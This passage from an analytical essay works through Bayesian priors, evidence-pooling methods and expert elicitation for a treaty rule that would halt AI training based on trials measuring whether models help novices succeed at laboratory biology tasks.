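In a halt rule the effect is a harm, and stopping means stopping training as well as the experiment. Each prior still makes one kind of error less likely, but the errors are different:

| Prior | Error it makes less likely in a drug trial | Error it makes less likely under a halt rule |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | Adopting a useless drug | Halting a harmless model |
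| Enthusiastic | Abandoning a useful drug | Clearing a dangerous model |

A skeptical prior is the permissive choice under a halt rule because it keeps training going, whereas for a drug regulator it is the cautious choice because it keeps unproven treatments away from patients. The "enthusiast" under a halt rule expects the model to be dangerous and wants strong evidence before believing otherwise.

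The statistician Peter Armitage raised a version of this problem in 1994, when he argued that regulators should take a drug's toxic effects at face value even if earlier studies had not shown them. Spiegelhalter and colleagues replied that some skepticism about a surprising harm is reasonable, but that their method would still stop a trial more readily for harm than for benefit. This is because a new drug has to show a worthwhile benefit to succeed, while a much weaker result can rule that benefit out. A halt rule has no such built-in asymmetry, so any caution has to come from a low c or from the prior.

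The usual justification for skeptical priors is also weaker for AI. Spiegelhalter and colleagues defended these priors because most new treatments don't work, and they accepted that skepticism would be less attractive in a field where new treatments usually do. AI models have improved with each generation, so a prior centered on no uplift is harder to defend for a new model than for a new cancer drug.

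When a skeptic and an enthusiast disagree about a drug, the trial continues and collects more data. Testing can also continue when they disagree about an AI model, but someone has to decide whether training continues in the meantime. A treaty that adopted the two priors without a rule for this case would leave open whether to halt training, which is the decision it was meant to make.

### Building the two priors

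The 1994 recipe requires an effect size that matters and a small probability. The skeptical prior is centered on no effect and assigns the small probability to effects larger than that size. The enthusiastic prior has the same spread but is centered on the effect that matters, so it assigns the same small probability to no effect or worse.

The recipe normally uses the effect that a trial was designed to detect. In a halt rule, the threshold a already defines the effect that matters, which here is a risk ratio of 2. The small probability is 5%.

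On the log scale, no uplift is 0 and a doubling is 0.69. On a normal curve, 5% of the probability lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of both priors is therefore

0.69 / 1.645 = 0.42

The skeptical prior has a mean of 0 and gives a 5% probability to a risk ratio above 2. The enthusiastic prior has a mean of 0.69 and gives a 50% probability to a ratio above 2, 5% to no uplift or a negative effect, and about 5% to a ratio above 4.

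Once the parties agree on the effect threshold and the 5%, those two values determine both priors, and no government has to reveal what it really believes. That is a considerable advantage in a negotiation. The 5% is a convention, but changing it to 1% or 10% does not remove the split in the example below.

### Updating both priors with the same trial

When the prior and the likelihood are both normal, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the trial's estimate. Each weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation, so the more precise source gets more weight.

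The pooled analysis by Hong and colleagues has a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.32 on the log scale, which gives it a weight of 9.77. Each prior has a weight of 1 / 0.42², or 5.67. The total is 15.44, of which the trial supplies 63% and the prior 37%. The posterior means are

skeptic: 0.63 × 0.33 + 0.37 × 0 = 0.21

enthusiast: 0.63 × 0.33 + 0.37 × 0.69 = 0.46

The posterior means correspond to risk ratios of about 1.23 for the skeptic and 1.59 for the enthusiast. Both posteriors have a standard deviation of 1 / √15.44, or 0.25, on the log scale. A doubling of risk is therefore about 1.9 standard deviations above the skeptic's mean and 0.9 above the enthusiast's. The probability that the risk more than doubles is about 3% under the skeptic's posterior and 18% under the enthusiast's.

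The same steps work for the trial's primary endpoint:

| Prior | Probability of RR above 2 before the trial | After the pooled analysis | After the primary endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Not defined | 13% (halt) | 6.5% (continue) |
| Skeptical | 5% (continue) | 3% (continue) | 1% (continue) |
| Enthusiastic | 50% (halt) | 18% (halt) | 20% (halt) |

With a flat prior, the verdict depended on which outcome the rule used. With a skeptical prior, the verdict is to continue training whichever outcome is used, and with an enthusiastic prior it is to halt. The prior is therefore more important for negotiators to settle than the outcome.

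The enthusiast is slightly more worried after the primary endpoint, in which people with models did a little worse, than after the pooled analysis, which suggests a modest uplift. The primary endpoint rests on only nine successes, so it moves the enthusiast less far from the starting belief.

The trial also changed neither decision. Even without it, the skeptic would have continued and the enthusiast would have halted. Both now think a doubling is less likely, but neither's probability has crossed the 10% line.

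One cause is the trial's low precision. When a trial has the usual 90% power to detect the effect that matters, the recipe gives each prior about a quarter of the trial's weight, or a fifth of the combined evidence. Here each prior supplies 37%, because so few novices finished the tasks that the trial provided less than half the information such a design assumes. Each prior carries as much weight as about 90 of the trial's participants.

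The split does not depend on fine details of the calculation. If the small probability in the recipe is 1%, the skeptic's posterior is 0.7% and the enthusiast's is 22%; if it is 10%, they are 5% and 16%. Using the published estimate of 1.42 instead of the midpoint of its interval raises the enthusiast's posterior to about 20% and barely changes the skeptic's.

The two states disagree only if the threshold c is between about 3% and 18%. At 30% both continue, and at 2% both halt. If a treaty required safeguards at 5% and a halt at 30%, the states would agree not to halt but still disagree about safeguards, which is a much less serious disagreement.

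### The prior that tips the verdict

Most governments would hold some view between these two. Where, then, does the verdict change? Keep the spread at 0.42 and move the center of the prior upward from no uplift. The probability of a doubling reaches 10% when the posterior mean is 1.28 standard deviations below 0.69, which is at 0.37. The prior mean m that produces this satisfies

0.63 × 0.33 + 0.37 × m = 0.37

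and the answer is m = 0.43, a risk ratio of about 1.54. A state whose prior is centered above that halts, and a state whose prior is centered below it continues.

It is hard to say whether 1.54 is a reasonable place to center a prior, and the figure changes with the spread. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the tipping point is 1.62. With a standard deviation of 1, it is only 1.03, so a state that expects no uplift but is very unsure would nearly reach the threshold. The probability that the tipping-point prior gives to dangerous uplift before the trial is much more stable, staying between 24% and 28% across all these spreads. The dispute about the shape of a prior can therefore be reduced to a question that a minister could answer: before the trial, did you think there was more than about a one in four chance that these models would double novices' success?

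Reverse-Bayes analysis starts with the data and a conclusion, rather than the data and a prior, and finds the prior a reader would need to resist that conclusion. In the discussion of the 1994 paper, G. B. Newman introduced a "Bayesian bigot", who refuses to believe in a treatment whatever the trial finds. Newman had in mind an experiment that seemed to support homeopathy, and suggested measuring how unrealistic the bigot's prior would have to be for the disbelief to survive the data. Bradley Carlin described work with Thomas Louis on finding all the priors that lead to a given decision. The statisticians Robert Matthews and Leonhard Held, with colleagues, have since developed the approach.

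The comparison in the bowel cancer trial rested on 192 deaths, and the death rate was about 1.5 times as high without the treatment. If a reader starts with a prior centered on no effect, that prior must carry as much evidence as the trial itself for the reader's 95% credible interval to still include no effect. It must be equivalent to another 192 deaths with no difference between the groups, which means the reader was 95% sure in advance that the ratio of death rates lay between 0.75 and 1.33. The skeptical prior that Spiegelhalter and colleagues used was equivalent to 120 deaths, so it was not firm enough. A doctor who has seen many cancer drugs disappoint might still find the firmer prior reasonable, and would then be entitled to remain unconvinced.

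A reverse analysis is attractive for rival states because the analysts don't have to choose anyone's prior. They publish the tipping point and let each government say which side it is on. But once the tipping point is public, a government can see which belief gives the verdict it wants and claim to have held it all along. Only a statement lodged before the trial can show that the government did hold that belief, because the reverse analysis shows only what it must have believed to reach the verdict.

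### How much data would bring them together?

After the pooled analysis, the two posterior means are 0.25 apart on the log scale. The gap is always the prior's share of the total weight multiplied by the original gap of 0.69, so it shrinks as the trial grows. To cut it to 0.05, which would put the two best estimates of the risk ratio within about 5% of each other, the total weight has to rise to

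5.67 × 0.69 / 0.05 = 78.2

The prior supplies 5.67 of this, so the trial must supply about 72.6, or 7.4 times as much as the real trial did. That would take about 1,140 participants similar to the original 153. If each worked the same 39 four-hour sessions, they would need about 178,000 hours of laboratory time.

Even this figure may be too low. The pooled estimate is a prediction for a typical task, and part of its uncertainty comes from differences between tasks. Adding participants on the same five tasks would not remove that part, so researchers would need more tasks as well as more participants.

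The states can reach the same verdict without sharing an estimate. If more data arrived and the estimate stayed the same, the enthusiast's probability would fall below 10% with about 1.7 times the present information, or about 260 participants. Both states would then continue training while still holding noticeably different beliefs. A treaty would therefore need a far smaller trial to secure agreement on the verdict than on the facts.

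### The EOLIA trial

Decades later, the EOLIA trial tested ECMO on 249 adults with a severe form of lung failure. *Extracorporeal Life Support*, a review of the evidence, reports that 44 of 124 patients in the ECMO group died, compared with 57 of 125 in the control group. The relative risk of death was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.04, p = 0.09), so by the usual convention the benefit was not significant.

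According to *Extracorporeal Gas Exchange for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, the organizers also stopped the trial early, at 75% of planned recruitment, under futility rules set in advance. By then 28% of the control group had received ECMO as a rescue treatment, which would tend to hide any benefit.

Goligher and colleagues reanalyzed the trial in 2018 with several priors. According to *Efficacy and Safety of Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation in Patients under Mechanical Ventilation*, they concluded that early ECMO can reduce deaths under a range of assumptions. The published interval is all we need to apply the 1994 method to the same data. Our skeptical prior is centered on no effect, with a 5% chance that ECMO cuts the risk of death by more than a third. Our enthusiastic prior is centered on a cut of exactly a third. The results below come from this simple calculation, not from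 Goligher and colleagues.

| Prior | Probability that ECMO reduces deaths | Probability that it cuts them by more than a third |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 96% | 22% |
| Skeptical | 92% | 6% |
| Enthusiastic | 99% | 26% |

The skeptic began with a 50% probability that ECMO helps at all and the enthusiast with 95%. After the trial, they were at 92% and 99%. They now agree strongly that it helps, even though the trial was inconclusive by a significance test, but they remain far apart on whether the benefit is large. The uplift trial shows a weaker version of the same pattern. The skeptic ends with a 79% probability of some uplift and the enthusiast with 97%, but they disagree about a doubling. Since a halt rule depends on the probability of a doubling, their agreement that the models probably help a little doesn't settle whether to halt.

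The EOLIA figures also cast doubt on the decision to stop for futility. Under the 1994 approach, monitors should stop for futility only when even an enthusiast would no longer expect a benefit, but an enthusiast who saw these data would be nearly certain of one.

*Efficacy and Safety of Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation in Patients under Mechanical Ventilation* urges caution about the reanalysis because Goligher and colleagues had not planned it before the trial, so they could have been looking for confirmation, and because most of their priors were "highly flexible". It treats the findings as hypotheses for further study. The criticism is fair, and it would matter more between rival states, where each side would assume that the other had picked its priors after seeing the results. Writing the recipe for the priors into an agreement before the trial would answer most of the criticism.

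### Do two extreme priors only restate the quarrel?

A critic could say this arithmetic is pointless because one state wanted to train, the other wanted to halt, and each got the answer it wanted from its own prior. Several statisticians made related complaints in 1994. Stuart Pocock found multiple priors cumbersome and objected that two Bayesian analyses of the same data need not agree. John Whitehead complained that the two priors express the hypothetical beliefs of hypothetical individuals. Jay Herson warned that drug companies would never offer a set of priors, for fear that the regulator would pick the least favorable one and call it the only reasonable choice. A state would have the same fear about its rival in negotiations.

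Spiegelhalter and colleagues answered that a trial meant to convince people with a wide range of beliefs has to be tested against those beliefs. Brophy and Joseph, in *Placing Trials in Context Using Bayesian Analysis*, similarly treat the subjectivity of priors as an advantage, because it lets people formally state and evaluate different opinions. The better test of the objection is how often the two priors would lead to different verdicts.

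In a trial as precise as the pooled analysis, the enthusiast accepts that training may continue if the observed risk ratio is below about 1.19, and the skeptic accepts a halt if it is above about 1.79. Between those values they disagree. The real estimate, at about 1.4, fell in the middle. Over many such trials the results would be:

| True effect of the model | Both continue | They disagree | Both halt |
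|---|---|---|---|
| No uplift | 71% | 25% | 4% |
| Success doubles | 5% | 31% | 64% |

The two priors would lead to the same verdict in about 7 out of 10 trials, and that verdict would nearly always be right. A single rule with a flat prior makes more mistakes on the same data, halting 19% of harmless models and clearing 10% of models that double success. The two-prior rule avoids many of these errors by leaving doubtful cases undecided.

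The objection therefore holds for this trial but not for the method in general. When both priors lead to the same verdict, their agreement is informative because the data could easily have failed to produce it. A state with a more extreme belief than either prior could still refuse to be convinced, but it would have to defend a prior outside a range that both sides had accepted in advance.

When the priors disagree, the states can use the size of the gap to decide whether another trial is worthwhile. Spiegelhalter and colleagues give a formula for predicting future results from present beliefs, although they warn that such predictions should come second to what the evidence already shows. If the trial were repeated with the same models and the same precision, the skeptical state would expect a 68% chance that the new results would persuade its rival to let training continue, and a 7% chance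 that they would persuade the skeptical state itself to halt. The enthusiastic state would put these chances at 44% and 21%. The skeptical state would therefore expect a 75% chance that the second trial would end the dispute, and the enthusiastic state 64%. The skeptical state would have the stronger reason to pay for the trial, because it wants to go on training and is more confident of winning the argument.

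## Which earlier evidence may be pooled with a trial, and at what weight?

The skeptical and enthusiastic priors come from a formula and use nothing that researchers have learned about AI and biology. To build a data-based prior, the parties would turn earlier studies of uplift into a probability distribution, then update it with the new trial. Statisticians call this borrowing. Rival states might accept it more readily than a prior based on belief, because anyone can check published data. But they would still have to decide which studies count and how much weight each one gets. In the invented example below, changing only the weight moves the probability of dangerous uplift from 13% to 41%.

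### What the earlier studies measured

Companies often report new models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a model answers on its own. According to METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on practical questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks on interpreting raw data from routine experiments. But such tests include no human novices and no control group, so their scores don't provide a risk ratio. Even two scores under the same benchmark name may not be comparable because, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, companies sometimes alter a published benchmark without clearly explaining the changes.

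In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 novices for eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours, and compared work done with several leading models to work done with the internet alone. Their headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, and a September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats that wording. But the 95% interval around the figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.4.

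The average also combines very different results across tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without. On a long virology design task, they scored 53% with models and 58% without, perhaps because everyone had received the key scientific paper. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice questions, switching between conditions from task to task, so a few individuals strongly influenced the result. The models often did better alone. On one molecular biology test they scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. A model's benchmark score therefore can't predict how well a person using it will do even on the same questions, let alone in a laboratory.

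Another ratio, 2.53, comes from a small Anthropic trial in which people planned how to acquire a bioweapon. It compares the average marks experts gave the plans, which were 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% without it. Every plan contained critical failures, so if success means a plan that would work, nobody in either group succeeded and no risk ratio can be calculated. Anthropic had decided that a ratio up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. With the control group at 25%, even perfect marks for everyone using the model would have produced a ratio of only 4. The trial could have reached the significant-risk level only through an alternative threshold Anthropic had set for raw uplift.

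Gupta and colleagues describe an older planning experiment with a contrary result. RAND compared 15 teams working with or without models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference in the viability of their plans.

Apart from the 153-person trial, there is little evidence from real laboratories. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure. Three of the five people with a ChatGPT model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Staff helped participants who got stuck, which makes any difference harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*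 (2025) describes an eight-person pilot from 2024 that found no evidence of uplift. The tasks were basic, and the internet-only group did surprisingly well, so the model had little room to help.

| Evidence | What the researchers counted | With AI | Without AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Correct answers by the model alone | – | – | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on computer-based tasks | Over 17% | About 5% | 3.4 (odds ratio 4.16) |
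| Anthropic's planning trial | Average mark for a written plan | 63% | 25% | 2.53 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, one attempt | People who finished the procedure | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, two attempts | People who finished the procedure | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.33 |
| Hong and colleagues, pooled model | Predicted success on a typical laboratory task | – | – | 1.42 |

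### Why the ratios cannot be averaged

The simple average of the five ratios is about 2.3, which is above the danger level of 2 in the running example, but it doesn't correspond to any measured quantity. Ratios of average marks and ratios of success rates measure different things, as do tests of answering questions and tests of growing cells.

Converting everything to one scale wouldn't solve this, because a ratio also depends on how hard the task is. The odds ratio of 4.16 corresponds to a risk ratio of 3.6 if 5% of people succeed without a model, but only 1.5 if 55% do, as in the cell culture task.

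The studies also define "novice" differently. Half of the participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues came from biological fields. For their written questions, Zhang and colleagues drew participants from subjects such as English and philosophy, while Gupta and colleagues required participants whose task was to plan a biological attack to have taken at least one college-level life sciences course. These differences could matter a good deal, since *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from a model than complete beginners do.

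Companies' benchmark results and the study by Zhang and colleagues both include the Virology Capabilities Test, so an analyst who treats them as independent is partly counting the same questions twice.

A cautious treaty would allow pooling only of studies in which people complete physical tasks. Even then, a country's verdict could depend on how analysts score a small study. Suppose they start from a flat prior and add the Los Alamos pilot, which tested ten laboratory employees, at full weight to the pooled result of the 153-person trial. The probability of a risk ratio above 2 is about 17% if they count only first attempts and about 7% if they count both, so the two methods fall on opposite sides of a 10% threshold.

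Those figures are rough because each group had only five people. The same formula gives the two-attempt result more than half the weight of the 153-person trial, only because most people succeeded, which makes the risk ratio look precise. Statistical precision doesn't show how relevant a study is, so the parties need another way to decide how much an old study should count.

### Four ways to borrow

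The power prior uses a fixed discount. The analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to a power δ between 0 and 1:

posterior(RR) ∝ likelihood(new data | RR) × likelihood(old data | RR)^δ × prior(RR)

The last term is the prior before either study, which we take to be flat from here on. Confusingly, a discount (δ) of 1 gives the old study full weight and a discount of 0 ignores it. With normal curves on the log scale, the formula multiplies the old study's weight by δ.

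To see the effect, invent an earlier laboratory study with similar novices and similar tasks. It found a risk ratio of 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.30 on the log scale. No such study exists. The logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92, and the study's weight is 1 / 0.30², or 11.11. The real trial has a mean of 0.33 and a weight of 9.77. At a discount of 0.5, the combined mean is

(9.77 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 11.11 × 0.92) / (9.77 + 0.5 × 11.11) = 0.54

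and the standard deviation is 0.26. The probability of a risk ratio above 2 is then 28%. Other discounts give other answers:

| Discount δ | The old study counts as | Best estimate of RR | Probability that RR exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No participants | 1.39 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 17 participants | 1.48 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 87 participants | 1.72 | 28% |
| 1 | 174 participants | 1.90 | 41% |

The second column gives the old study's weight as an equivalent number of participants in the real trial. If a treaty halts training at 30%, the verdict changes at a discount of about 0.58. If it halts at 10% but uses the skeptical prior, the verdict changes at about 0.59. Two governments could therefore agree on the trial, the thresholds and the prior but still disagree about whether the discount should be 0.5 or 0.6, and the power prior provides no way to settle this.

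A mixture prior turns the discount into a question about relevance. It combines a prior based on the old study with a vague one that says very little:

prior(RR) = w × old(RR) + (1 − w) × vague(RR)

This approach requires choosing w, the probability that the old evidence applies to the new situation. Suppose the vague part is centered on no uplift with a standard deviation of 1, which allows anything from about a sevenfold reduction to a sevenfold increase. With the invented study, the probability of dangerous uplift is 16% if w is 0.2, 26% if w is 0.5, and 35% if w is 0.8. The meaning of w is at least easier for a minister to understand than that of an exponent.

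Making the vague part of the prior very wide can raise w. The new data change w according to how well each part predicted the new result, and a very wide prior predicts any particular result badly because it spreads its probability over absurd values. If the standard deviation of the vague part is 10 instead of 1, a starting w of 0.5 rises to 0.90 and the probability of dangerous uplift rises from 26% to 38%. A state that wanted a halt could therefore propose the wider prior and claim that it was being more neutral.

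Hierarchical models treat the studies as members of a family. Hong and colleagues used one to connect different tasks, and analysts can use the same idea to connect different studies. Each study has its own true effect, and those effects vary around a shared average:

log RR in study i ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here ~ means "follows this distribution", μ is the shared average, and τ is the spread between studies, which somebody must choose or estimate. If τ is 0, every study measures the same effect and the earlier study gets full weight. A larger τ gives it less weight.

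The remaining method adds a bias term, which says how far the old study's true effect may differ from the new one's:

log RR (old) = log RR (new) + bias, with bias ~ Normal(b, σ²)

In 1976, Stuart Pocock proposed a bias term of this kind for medical trials that reuse old control groups. The analyst chooses b, the expected bias, and σ, the uncertainty about it.

When b is 0 and the analyst fixes τ in advance, the hierarchical model and the bias term give exactly the same answers as a power prior. If s is the standard deviation of the old study, here 0.30, then

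δ = s² / (s² + 2τ²) = s² / (s² + σ²)

The 2 appears because both studies can differ from the shared average. A discount of 0.5 corresponds to a τ of 0.21 or a σ of 0.30, so the true risk ratios in the two studies would typically differ by a factor of about 1.35. A discount of 0.1 corresponds to a τ of 0.64 or a σ of 0.90, and a factor of about 2.5. Negotiators would do better to argue about these factors than about δ, because a biologist can judge how much two studies are likely to differ.

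Unlike a discount, a bias term can also move the old estimate up or down. With σ still at 0.30 and no expected bias in the old study, the probability of dangerous uplift is 28%, as before. If analysts think the study overstated the risk ratio by a factor of 1.5, perhaps because its tasks were unusually easy to explain in text, the probability falls to 12%. If they think it understated the ratio by the same factor, the probability rises to 49%. The direction of the expected bias matters more here than the size of the discount.

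### When old and new results conflict

A fixed discount stays the same whatever the new trial finds. Suppose the trial had found a risk ratio of 0.8 with the same precision. Its 95% interval would run from 0.43 to 1.50, barely overlapping the invented study's interval of 1.39 to 4.50. Pooling the two at full weight would still give an estimate of 1.47 with an interval of 0.96 to 2.25. That interval is narrower on the log scale than either study's own, so the pooled estimate would imply more confidence than either study justified, even though neither study makes 1.47 likely.

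Adaptive discounting avoids this by reducing the old study's weight when its results disagree with the new trial's. A mixture prior does so automatically. In this case, a starting w of 0.5 would fall to 0.08, and the new trial would largely determine the conclusion. A hierarchical model also does so if the analyst estimates τ from the data instead of fixing it.

The actual trial is too imprecise for its data to settle the dispute by choosing the discount. The gap between its result and the invented study's is 1.3 times the standard deviation that chance alone would produce, so the studies might or might not agree. In the mixture, the data move w only from 0.5 to 0.51. In the hierarchical model, the observed gap is only about 1.1 times as probable if the invented study deserves full weight as if it deserves a tenth of its weight. Adaptive methods work best when there is plenty of new data,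 which is also when there is little need to borrow from earlier studies.

Adaptive rules can also discard the wrong study, because a conflict between two results doesn't show which one is misleading. If a developer ran a careless trial in which participants made poor use of the model, the low result would conflict with worrying earlier evidence, and an adaptive rule would discard the earlier evidence. An advantage of a fixed discount in a treaty between rivals is that both sides know beforehand how much the earlier study can affect the verdict. The treaty could also require an inquiry into any large conflict before anyone calculates a posterior.

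### Evidence that goes out of date

The 153-person trial is itself old evidence. METR notes that four frontier models came out while it was running. Discounting the trial for age makes a halt more likely, as any loss of precision does here. With a flat prior and no other study, halving the trial's weight raises the probability of dangerous uplift from 13% to 21%.

A discount for age also leaves the estimate unchanged, and there are reasons to think the estimate should rise. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalyzed the trial's chat records and notebooks with colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio. They found that the mid-2025 models had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. In the cloning task, the original count suggested that 56 people with models had chosen the right materials, but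 the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, so bad advice from the models may explain many failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill.

Suppose newer models had given better advice, putting all 60 people who requested materials on the right path, and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 of the 77 people with models would have succeeded, instead of 12. If the internet group's result stayed the same, the risk ratio for cloning would rise from 0.85 to about 1.75. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right path despite poor advice may also have been better in the laboratory. The ratio would still be below 2, but a reassuring result can quickly go out of date as models improve.

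For the whole trial, if newer models raise the risk ratio by a quarter, the probability of dangerous uplift rises from 13% to 33%. Other corrections could lower that probability, and METR says researchers don't yet know whether trials like this overstate or understate real-world effects. It does give one reason to suspect an understatement: many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models. Four in ten never uploaded an image, though images might have helped them find out what had gone wrong.

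Benchmarks could be useful because they are the only tests that can keep up with new models. Analysts could use the improvement in scores since mid-2025 to set b in the bias term, without pooling the scores as if they were trial results. But nobody knows how many points on a benchmark correspond to a given rise in laboratory success. One large trial gives only one pairing of benchmark score and laboratory success, which isn't enough to estimate the slope between them. In 2025, Anthropic likewise wrote that it was not sure how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

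### Should each trial stand alone?

One reason to pool earlier evidence with a trial is that trials are scarce. The 153-person trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to METR. For ethical reasons, every trial must use stand-in tasks, each of which covers only a small part of the danger. METR recommends that policymakers consider all the evidence, with a trial as perhaps the most important part. Using only the latest trial would discard information that everyone will use informally anyway.

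*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the main argument against pooling: policymakers cannot add up findings from studies that use different definitions, outcomes and methods of analysis, and a single study provides evidence only about the people, tasks and AI system it tested. This description closely fits the existing studies of uplift.

Pooling also causes more mistakes when the old study is misleading. Under the 10% rule with a flat prior, adding the invented study at a discount of 0.5 raises the share of harmless models stopped from 19% to 43%, and adding it at full weight raises it to 69%. At a discount of 0.5, the rule also stops 98% of dangerous models instead of 90%, but that is a small gain for more than twice as many needless halts. A misleadingly low result would instead let more dangerous models through.

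These are good reasons to borrow very little, but a halt rule can't let each trial stand alone. The trial will nearly always have tested an earlier or unfinished model, and by the argument in *Principles and Guidelines* its result applies only to that model. Anyone who uses the result to decide about a newer model is assuming something about how the two are related. Leaving out the bias term means assuming that the bias is zero, which is one of the less plausible values for AI models.

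A defensible rule would therefore pool only laboratory trials that count completed tasks, and give the pilots little or no weight. It would use an explicit bias term to correct older trials for their age, and the parties would fix the list of studies and every discount before the new results arrived. The value of b would still be a matter of judgment, because the present data can't determine it.

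METR proposes running trials about twice a year, and says that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. If each new trial kept the same tasks and included one model from the previous trial, researchers could compare generations of models directly. After a few years they would have an estimate of how fast uplift grows and how much it varies, and the parties could base b and τ on it instead of negotiating over them.

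## Can experts supply the prior?

Earlier studies cannot show how much more a new model helps novices than the last one did, so someone has to judge it. Expert elicitation is a structured way to turn the judgment of people who know the field into probabilities. Doctors have planned a trial around a prior made this way. 77 forecasters also predicted the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues before seeing them, and most expected far more people with models to succeed than actually did.

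### From an opinion to a curve

Most experts can answer simple questions about a risk ratio, though few could draw a probability curve for it. Interviewers usually ask for quantiles, values that the true figure has a stated chance of falling below. In *Expert elicitation*, Oakley describes the challenges of helping the expert to be neither overconfident nor underconfident and of building a full distribution from only a few judgments.

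Suppose a facilitator asks a biologist about the uplift from a new model. The biologist thinks the risk ratio is as likely to be above 1.5 as below it, and gives it a one in four chance of being below 1.2 and a one in four chance of being above 2.0. The logarithms of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 are 0.18, 0.41 and 0.69. On a normal curve, the quarter points lie 0.674 standard deviations either side of the mean, so

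standard deviation = (0.69 − 0.18) / (2 × 0.674) = 0.38

The best-fitting mean is the average of the three logarithms, 0.43, which corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.53. The curve comes close to every answer but doesn't match any exactly, because the answers are not quite symmetrical.

The facilitator then shows the biologist what the curve implies. It gives a 13% chance that models make novices less successful and a 5% chance that the risk ratio is above about 2.9. It also carries as much weight as about 110 participants in the 153-person trial. If any of this looks wrong to the biologist, they change the answers and refit the curve.

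Small changes in the biologist's answers can change whether training halts. This prior, combined with the pooled analysis of the trial, gives a 9% probability that the risk ratio exceeds 2, so a rule with a 10% threshold lets training continue. If the biologist had given an upper value of 2.2 instead of 2.0, a difference hardly anyone could detect in their own opinion, the probability would be 11% and training would halt.

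The layout of the questionnaire may also affect the answers. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, randomly varied how they asked people to predict experimental results. The forecasts changed little overall, but people who answered on a slider with a wider range gave higher numbers. A treaty that relied on priors elicited from experts would have to specify the questionnaire as well as the panel.

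### Discussion or scores

A panel of experts produces many distributions, but a halt rule needs a single prior. The Sheffield method, which Oakley developed with the statistician Tony O'Hagan, uses discussion to reach one. Experts first answer alone, then compare their reasons and agree on a distribution that an impartial observer might hold after listening to them.

Roger Cooke's classical method instead uses a formula to combine the experts' judgments. Experts also answer about ten questions from their field whose true answers the analysts know or will soon learn (Cooke and Colson, 2015, *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*). Two scores set each expert's weight (Hanea and Nane, *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*). The calibration score measures whether the true answers fall where the expert's probabilities imply they should, and the information score rewards narrow ranges.

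Suppose two experts each give ten ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Expert A misses twice and Expert B misses six times, with the misses evenly split between too high and too low. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly by luck, which is 0.83 for A and 0.002 for B. Each expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by a score for how informative the ranges are, so A gets about 150 times as much weight as B even if B's ranges are three times as informative.

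*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 professional studies, but the analysts scored the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. A proper test needs the true answers to the questions the experts were hired to answer, and those seldom become known. Analysts can set the weights on some of the questions with known answers and test them on the others, but ten questions are too few to split into two useful sets.

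Few researchers have compared the Sheffield and classical methods directly. Williams did so in a thesis, using elicitations for a study of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. The two methods did best of those compared, and every method of combining opinions beat an expert picked at random. This is good evidence for using a panel, but it does little to show which of the two methods is better. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) lists the qualitative information produced by a Sheffield meeting as a further benefit.

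Rival states would probably find Cooke's method easier to accept, because nobody has to reach agreement and anyone can recalculate the weights. Suitable calibration questions are hard to find, though. Very few uplift trials exist, and an expert who is well calibrated on virology may not be well calibrated on what undergraduates can do with a chatbot.

### What 77 forecasters expected

In August 2025, while the trial was under way, the nonprofit running it contacted the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey that followed. The institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

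| Group | Median forecast without models | Median forecast with models | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The trial's own planning figures, about 19% and 40%, also implied that models would roughly double the success rate.

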